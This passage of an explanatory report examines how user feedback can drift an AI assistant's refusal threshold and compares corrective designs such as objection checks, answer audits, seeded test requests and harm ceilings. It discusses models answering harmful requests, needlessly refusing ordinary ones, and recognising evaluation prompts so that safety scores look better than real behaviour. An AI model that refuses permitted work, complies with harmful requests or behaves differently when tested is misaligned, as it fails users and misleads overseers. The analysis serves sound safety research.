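The share of views roughly tripled in a year and a half, but Meta's explanations include a looser threshold, a change in what people posted and a change in how reviewers labelled the samples, and each may be right for its period. The labelling change in particular makes earlier and later figures hard to compare. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, makes a similar objection to Meta's figures for early 2025, arguing that the new policies also changed how the company assesses and reports violations.

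Records of AI assistants have the same problems. Some differences in refusals come from deliberate policy or the law. In the Wikipedia test, DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on subjects that are sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Changes in what users ask can also alter a company's count of refusals. Dai and colleagues avoided that problem by sending the same pages each time, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had changed its policy, its training data or the model itself.

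*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5 Thinking and the older o3, which had different safety training but also differed in architecture, data and general ability. OpenAI therefore trained another pair of models that differed only in their safety training.

To test for drift, a developer would similarly need to train one copy of a model with users' objections and another without them, then test both on harmful and harmless requests. Han and colleagues came close to this design with their three models, but those models learned from hearts instead of objections, and also learned from a safety score based on experts' judgments throughout training.

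## Corrective feedback designs and how far they have been tested

Feedback causes upward drift because users object to correct refusals and almost nobody reports harmful compliance. A developer can filter out those objections, find another way to count harmful compliances, or change the assistant so that less depends on a yes-or-no refusal. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from related problems, such as airport screening and content moderation, and none comes from testing them against drift in a deployed assistant.

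### Checking whether an objection was justified

The correction that takes the least work is for the developer to review each refusal that drew an objection before training on it. If the refusal was correct, the developer discards the objection, which brings b, the objection rate for correct refusals, close to zero.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such a check into the training of a reward model. They first had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled 82% as expressing no clear opinion of the previous reply, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages themselves and noticed that some of the negative ones were complaints about correct refusals.

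Their full method sorts follow-up messages into five classes: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Messages without strong evidence either way count as neutral. The researchers moved about 12,000 neutral cases into the positive group because the user had praised a similar exchange within two turns, and dropped the rest. They scored the remaining 186,000 replies from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, and trained the reward model to predict the score.

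Before training, the researchers used a language model to sort every reply in the two negative classes into answers, refusals of safe requests, and refusals of harmful or sensitive requests. Complaints about refusals of safe requests stayed in the data as negative feedback. The researchers treated refusals of harmful or sensitive requests as justified and corrected their labels. This relabeling affected only about 572 replies, or 0.3% of the data.

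They retrained the smaller of their two reward models with one step left out at a time to see what each step contributed. The test, RM-Bench, gives a reward model a refusal and a helpful answer to the same prompt. The refusal is the better reply if the prompt is sensitive, and the helpful answer is better if it is ordinary. The table adds estimates of d' and c, counting each wrong choice on an ordinary prompt as a preference for refusing.

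| Version of the reward model | Preferred refusing sensitive prompts | Preferred refusing ordinary prompts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.4% | 28.0% | 1.89 | −0.36 |
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 3.0% | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Without the added positive cases | 68.3% | 22.5% | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Without either | 39.7% | 4.5% | 1.43 | 0.98 |

Leaving out the check raised the threshold by about 1.6 and lowered sensitivity by about 0.6. The theory predicts both changes when a model learns from objections to correct refusals, and this is the most direct evidence for them so far. The size of the shift is uncertain because the scores seem sensitive to small changes in the data. Leaving out the added positive cases, which had no obvious connection with refusals, also raised the threshold by half a unit. The experiment measured a reward model's preferences, not an assistant's refusals.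 When Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, they tested the result on mathematics, instruction following and writing.

The check also made the reward model prefer refusing more ordinary prompts, 28% compared with 3% without it. One possible reason is that the check's instructions treat any refusal of a "harmful / sensitive" request as justified, and list sexual content and self-harm as examples. A refusal of a harmless question about one of these subjects could therefore pass as correct. In the drift equation, such a check lowers a, the objection rate for needless refusals, as well as b.

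The outcome also depends on how the developer treats unjustified objections. Suppose a fifth of all refused users object and nobody reports harmful compliance. If the developer discards objections to correct refusals, the threshold still rises without limit, but much more slowly. If each of these objections counts as a vote for refusing, it lowers the threshold, which settles at about 0.6. The assistant then answers about 39 of the 200 harmful requests. This balance point depends on who objects, not on how much harm the assistant does. If needlessly refused users objected four times as often as correctly refused users, the threshold would settle at about 1.2, and the assistant would answer about 80 harmful requests.

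Mistakes by the checker weaken the design further. Suppose someone reports 1% of harmful compliances, and the checker discards nine in ten objections to correct refusals. The threshold then settles at about 2.1, where the assistant answers 72% of harmful requests, compared with 95% without a checker and 59% with a perfect one.

Even a perfect check can't reveal harmful compliance, because it examines only replies that users disliked. In the method used by Peng and colleagues, the checker labels any answer "answered", whether or not the assistant should have refused. If a fraudster writes "thanks, this solves it", the reply goes in the highest class and the reward model learns to score it highly.

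### Auditing a sample of answers

To find harmful compliances, someone has to look at answers that drew no complaint. A developer can pick answers at random and ask trained reviewers whether the assistant should have refused. Each harmful compliance they find represents others they did not see, so an answer that had one chance in 100 of being sampled counts 100 times. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. On average, this weighting has the same effect as raising m, the reporting rate for harmful compliances, to 100%. If reviewers also audit refusals the same way, the developer no longer needs users' objections to adjust the threshold.

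Harmful compliances are rare, so a small random sample estimates their number poorly. At c = 1, the assistant in the running example gives 9,801 answers, of which 62 are harmful compliances. A random 1% of the answers is 98 items, with an average of 0.6 harmful compliances. More than half of such samples contain none, which would suggest that the assistant never helps with harm. A sample with one gives an estimate of 100. If each estimated harmful compliance lowers the threshold by 0.01, that one answer lowers it by a whole unit.

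Reviewers find more harmful compliances if they look where harm is likely. At c = 1, only 642 answered requests have scores between 0 and 1, just below the threshold, but they include 48 of the 62 harmful compliances. The table compares four ways to allocate 98 labels. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated total, whose true value is 62.

| Which answers the reviewers see | Harmful compliances found, on average | Standard error |
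|---|---|---|
| 98 at random | 0.6 | 78 |
| 50 from just below the threshold, 48 from the rest | 3.8 | 56 |
| 80 from just below the threshold, 18 from the rest | 6.0 | 84 |
| Chance of review proportional to the square root of the probability of harm | 4.3 | 39 |

Reviewing mostly answers near the threshold finds ten times as many harmful compliances as random sampling but gives a slightly worse estimate of the total. When 80 labels go to answers near the threshold, only 18 are left for the other 9,159, so each harmful compliance found among those 18 adds about 500 to the estimate. The square-root rule avoids this by changing the chance of review gradually. It halves the standard error, which would otherwise take four times as many labels.

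For an assistant with heavy traffic, estimating the number of harmful compliances to within about 25% (one standard error) would take some 2,500 random labels, or 600 if the developer's scores predict harm accurately and are used to choose the sample. These figures depend on how rare harm is and hardly at all on the total number of requests. Poor scores make the audit less efficient but don't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, for a similar design, that the scores only divide the outputs into groups, and the statistical guarantee comes from random sampling within each group.

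A developer who only wants to know whether the threshold is too high needs far fewer labels. At c = 1, about 29% of the requests that score exactly at the threshold are harmful. If a harmful compliance is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, that share should be about 2%. Fifty labelled requests from near the threshold would include about 14 harmful ones instead of about one, which is enough to show that the threshold is too high. This check also avoids a weakness of error correction, because it directly compares the odds of harm with how much worse a harmful compliance is than a needless refusal.

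Researchers in other fields already sample this way. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) checked a language model that looks for pregnancies in police crash reports, and sampled uncertain cases heavily. Weighting kept the estimate unbiased, but the reviewers confirmed only 27 negative cases, so the study gives only a loose limit on the model's false-positive rate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) simulated audits of online comments whose true labels were known. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer less than 90% of the time in 47 of the test combinations with uniform sampling, compared with 12 with a stratified design.

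Rare violations are hard to measure even with better sampling. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an audit that deliberately included many flagged transcripts, but its reviewers struggled to find 100 real violations, and the estimates remained imprecise.

When harm is rare, reviewers' false alarms distort the count more than their misses do, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains for content moderation. In the running example at c = 1, reviewers who wrongly flagged 1% of proper answers would add 97 false cases of harmful compliance to the 62 real ones.

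*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) used simulated feedback on text classification to test whether better use of ordinary feedback could replace paid labels. Learning from failures as well as successes helped, but results still fell short of training on full labels, and more data did not narrow the gap.

### Seeding requests whose right treatment is known

Many airports use threat image projection to give screeners practice with rare threats and measure how well they find them. The system inserts X-ray images of weapons into a small share of passengers' bag images, usually 1–4%, and then tells the screener whether the threat was real or projected.

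A developer could similarly mix requests with agreed labels into an assistant's traffic. If the developer uses them only for measurement, they show whether the threshold has moved, with the precision worked out earlier for test requests. If the assistant also learns from its mistakes on them, answering a harmful one lowers the threshold, which objections from refused users never do. Suppose a fifth of refused users object, nobody reports harmful compliance, and the developer adds harmful requests equal to 1% of ordinary traffic. If each one that the assistant answers lowers the threshold by one step, the threshold settles at about 1.1 instead of rising forever. With 3%, it settles at about 0.7. The developer can therefore control where the threshold settles by changing how many harmful requests to add.

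In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years, to find out whether the scores distinguish good screeners from poor ones. Reliability, the share of the differences in scores that reflects real differences between people, reached 0.7 after about 100 threats per screener. Reaching that level later in the study took up to 189 threats, because most screeners had become good at the test and their scores differed less.

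The scores also predicted how well screeners found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding an item were nearly 50% higher for screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats. Seeded cases can therefore indicate how well screeners detect real threats, but screeners found projected threats more often than smuggled items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean they would catch 90% of real threats.

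Part of this gap may come from projected threats that look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners 600 images with projected threats. Poor alignment affected about one image in six and made the threat easier to spot. They estimate that without it the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so the effect of this flaw alone is too small to ruin the test.

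Easy seeds would do more harm in an assistant that learned from them, because it would rarely get them wrong and so they would rarely push the threshold down. Suppose the harmful seeds score half a unit higher than real harmful requests. With seeds at 1% of traffic, the threshold then settles at about 1.4 instead of 1.1, and the assistant answers 90 of the 200 real harmful requests instead of 70.

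Language models may also recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six open models, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, it ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes earlier studies that link such recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores. If an assistant recognised the seeded requests as tests, a developer could measure a lower refusal threshold on them than the assistant used for everyone else.

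A partial safeguard is to compare how often a model mentions being tested when it answers seeded requests and when it answers real ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used this check and found similar rates in deployment and on its safety tests, except for its test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). But models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites a finding that models without step-by-step reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time. Seeds based on real users' requests should be harder to recognise as tests than ones researchers invent.

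Buser and colleagues also had no usable record of false alarms in their airport data, so a screener who stopped every other bag would have scored well. To avoid this gap, an AI developer must include harmless requests among the seeds. Otherwise the assistant could pass by refusing too much, and the seeds would only push the threshold down.

Seeding also mostly moves the threshold rather than sharpening judgment. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested a protocol in which people searching for simulated tumours also saw many extra images that always contained one, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. Compared with having two people check each image, the protocol led to more hits and more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe had hoped to improve sensitivity, so they advised against a clinical trial. Drift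 correction aims to move the threshold, but the experiment suggests that better detection on seeded requests may come with more needless refusals.

### Apple tasting and the price of exploration

Computer scientists have studied one-sided feedback since 1992, when Helmbold and colleagues introduced a problem called apple tasting. A worker at a packing plant inspects apples one at a time and decides whether to taste each one. Tasting reveals whether the apple is bad, but a tasted apple can't be sold. If the worker lets a bad apple through, nobody at the plant finds out. Grant and Leslie point out in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) that companies looking for credit card fraud have the same problem, because they learn whether a payment was fraudulent only by investigating it.

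The worker can escape this trap by exploring, which means tasting some apples that look fine. Suppose T apples go past and the worker tastes a random share q of those that would otherwise go untasted. That wastes up to qT good apples. Suppose also that a worker with full feedback would need to let through M₋ bad apples before learning to recognise them. With exploration, the worker learns from only a share q of such mistakes, so learning takes about M₋/q of them. The total cost is about:

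qT + M₋/q

It is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), which gives 2√(T·M₋). This is the main term in the bound Helmbold and colleagues proved. The bound also includes M₊, the number of good apples the same worker would wrongly taste with full feedback. With 10,000 apples and an M₋ of 4, the worker should explore 2% of the time and can expect at most about 400 mistakes besides M₊, or 4% of the apples. With a million apples and the same M₋, the limit is about 4,000, or 0.4%.

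Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, extended this to cases where no rule fits all the labels. They showed that regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule, can grow as slowly as about √T over T rounds. When some rule does fit all the labels, they found that the expected number of mistakes stays constant, grows as √T, or grows as T, in which case learning fails. Which of these happens depends on how complicated the possible rules are. One-sided feedback therefore slows learning but doesn't usually prevent it, provided that the learner explores.

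A learner can explore without acting at random, but this can lead to many more mistakes when labels are unreliable. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) showed that if the best rule makes k mistakes over T rounds, a learner that explores at random makes on the order of k + √T mistakes, while one that never acts at random makes on the order of √(kT) in all but the easiest problems. With a million rounds and k = 10,000, that is about 11,000 mistakes compared with 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

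For an assistant, refusing corresponds to tasting, because refusals are what users react to, so exploring would mean refusing requests that look fine. In the running example at c = 1, refusing a random 2% of the requests it would otherwise answer would add about 195 needless refusals to the existing 61 and prevent about one harmful compliance. Few companies would accept this. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) makes the same point about banks, which would be unlikely to approve hugely unprofitable loans just to gather information.

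The assistant would also learn less from the extra refusals than the worker learns from tasting. If users object equally often to correct and needless refusals, neither refusing nor answering gives any information about harm. In the classification Grant and Leslie describe, apple tasting is "easy", but this version would be "hopeless", and the learner would keep making mistakes at a constant rate.

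The worker can't inspect an apple that has left the plant, but an assistant's answers stay in the log, so a developer can have reviewers label 196 of them without refusing anyone. The theory of exploration is therefore an argument for audit labels, and it also suggests that choosing which answers to label can help. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami let the learner choose which items to predict and in what order. For some kinds of rule, the number of mistakes then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items.

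### Larger steps and ceilings on harm

Giving each report of harmful compliance more weight in training multiplies m in the drift equation. Suppose a fifth of refused users object and someone reports 1% of harmful compliances. For the threshold to settle at 1.0, each report must move it 65 times as far as an objection does, and for it to settle at 0, about 1,260 times as far. With steps that unequal, the developer would have to make the upward step from each objection tiny, or one report would send the threshold far below zero.

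The right ratio also depends on the true reporting rate, which no developer knows. If the developer chooses a ratio of 1,260 but people report only 0.1% of harmful compliances, the threshold settles at about 0.7, and the assistant answers 44 harmful requests instead of 13. No ratio helps if people don't report any harmful compliances.

A ceiling on harm removes the need to guess a ratio. In Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model learns to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, learns to score harm. Training then looks for the most helpful assistant whose average harm stays below a ceiling d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity that it maximises:

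average of [helpfulness − λ × (harm − d)]

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the weight on harm. During training, it rises when harm exceeds the ceiling and falls when harm is below it. A ceiling in Meta's experiment with hearts could have offset safety's shrinking share of the total weight.

In the running example, suppose the ceiling is 20 harmful compliances per 10,000 requests. The threshold can then rise only to about 0.22, however many users object. But the ceiling applies only to measured harm. If the cost model misses half of all harmful compliances, the assistant can give 40 harmful answers per 10,000 requests before it reaches the ceiling, and the threshold can rise to about 0.66. The cost model learns from harmfulness labels, so this design needs audit labels at least as much as the others do. A cost model trained on old labels might also miss new kinds of harm.

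The ceiling also applies to an average, so drift in a small topic can go unnoticed, as it can with a single test set. A developer could set a separate ceiling for each dangerous topic, but would then need enough labels for each one.

Researchers are still improving the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several variants, including HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that harm is below the ceiling rather than only controlling expected harm. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against harm as the model writes. This would suit a developer worried about drift, because a setting outside the model is easy to inspect and reverse. In constrained training, the model from the final step, which is the one developers release, may not be stable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment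 via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a more stable way to update the assistant and λ together.

Safe RLHF learns helpfulness from labelled preferences, not from users' objections, so its results support the general method but don't show how well a ceiling would hold against feedback that steadily rewards harmful compliance.

### Replacing refusals with safe completions

The designs so far have the model either refuse or answer. With safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, the model can answer fully, give general guidance without usable details, or decline and suggest something else.

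According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, one reward model scores each response for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and training multiplies the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous answer gets zero however much the user would like it. If the safety and helpfulness scores were added, a strong enough preference for helpfulness could outweigh the danger. Good alternatives and clear reasons also raise the helpfulness score, so a considerate refusal can earn more than a flat one.

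Multiplying helpfulness by safety still allows a model to trade some safety for helpfulness. A response with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.8 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness of 0.7. If users' reactions determined the helpfulness score, those reactions could still pull the model towards minor violations.

OpenAI tested two models that differed only in safety training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. Compared with refusal training, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer. Safety was about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal acts. Among safe responses to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

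In a separate test, three to five people compared the two models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses to be safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties.

The mistakes also became less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of the older o3's. The matched pair, a fairer comparison, showed a similar shift across the main set of prompts.

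Safe completions affect several parts of the drift equation. They give users fewer refusals to object to, and the user studies suggest that people mind partial help less than a refusal. A lower objection rate helps only a little by itself. If someone reports 1% of harmful compliances, halving both objection rates from 20% to 10% lowers the balance point only from 3.2 to 2.8. The reduction in severity probably matters more, because each harmful compliance does less harm, which raises the best threshold.

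Under this design, drift can also occur in how much detail the answers give. A user who gets a general overview of how car thieves work may reply, "Can you be more specific?" This looks like an ordinary complaint about quality, the most common kind of feedback in the chat logs. A developer who trains on it would teach the assistant to add the details it had left out for safety. The refusal rate would stay the same, so only an audit of the answers would reveal the change. OpenAI compared models at a single point in time and did not train them further on such complaints.

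*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of changing how the model refuses requests, but not which ones it refuses. The refusals now explain the problem and offer alternatives. This could reduce objections without giving users more of what the model withholds.

### Who sets the standard for an audit

Most of these designs rely on someone to judge whether a request deserved a refusal, and reviewers have their own thresholds. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, shows how hard cases near a threshold can be. Researchers reviewed 50 items on which their classifier was unsure and judged 22 to be real flaws and 19 harmless. The experts disagreed about the other nine.

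A small bias in reviewers can move the assistant's threshold a long way. Suppose reviewers label every request and the assistant learns from every error, so that its threshold should settle near 1.0. If reviewers wrongly call 10% of harmful requests harmless, it settles at about 1.1. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless requests harmful, it settles at about 0.7, and needless refusals rise from 61 to about 140. The second bias has a larger effect despite its lower error rate because harmless requests are so common.

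The people who write the policy also decide what counts as an error. OpenAI's automated graders judged responses against its content policy, whereas its human reviewers never saw the policy and used their own judgment. Both preferred the safe-completion model, which makes the result more convincing, although they applied different standards. OpenAI had also changed its policy on illegal behaviour from refusing requests that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing to considering whether the response would make harmful action materially easier. A refusal that was correct under the old policy can therefore be needless under the new one, and a developer who compares audits from before and after such a change could mistake it for drift.

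A developer has commercial reasons to prefer a lenient standard, since refusals annoy customers. Outside reviewers don't share this motive, but they may know less about what a given answer would enable. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could publish the standard and outside experts could apply it, with some requests going to several reviewers to measure disagreement. Mixing in cases with agreed labels would also show whether reviewers' thresholds were moving, as people's thresholds can when harmful cases become rarer.

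The developer should also choose the sampling method before anyone sees the labels. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how a random audit of discarded items can bound how much a search has missed, but the guarantee fails if someone adjusts the search after seeing the results. Similarly, a developer who tunes an assistant on an audit sample needs a new sample to measure the assistant's performance.

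| Design | What it changes | Main assumption | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking objections | Lowers b, and perhaps a | The checker recognises correct refusals | Some needless refusals pass as correct | Moderate for reward models, none for harmful compliances |
| Auditing answers and refusals | Raises m towards 100% and can replace a and b | Reviewers make few false alarms | Hundreds or thousands of expert labels, and access to private chats | Strong for the statistics, untested against drift |
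| Seeding known requests | Adds a downward push and measures both errors | The assistant can't tell seeds from real requests | Writing and replacing realistic requests | Moderate from airports, weak for assistants |
| Exploring through extra refusals | Gathers more reactions to refusals | Reactions show whether a refusal was right | Many more needless refusals | Strong in theory, but the assumption fails for objections |
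| Larger downward steps | Multiplies m | Some people report harm, at a known rate | Slow or unstable learning | Calculation only |
| A ceiling on harm | Adjusts the downward push automatically | The cost model detects most harm | Harm labels for every important topic | Moderate for training on labelled preferences, untested with objections |
| Safe completions | Reduces refusals, objections and the severity of errors | Graders can recognise unsafe detail | Drift may move into the level of detail | Good for safety and helpfulness, none for drift |
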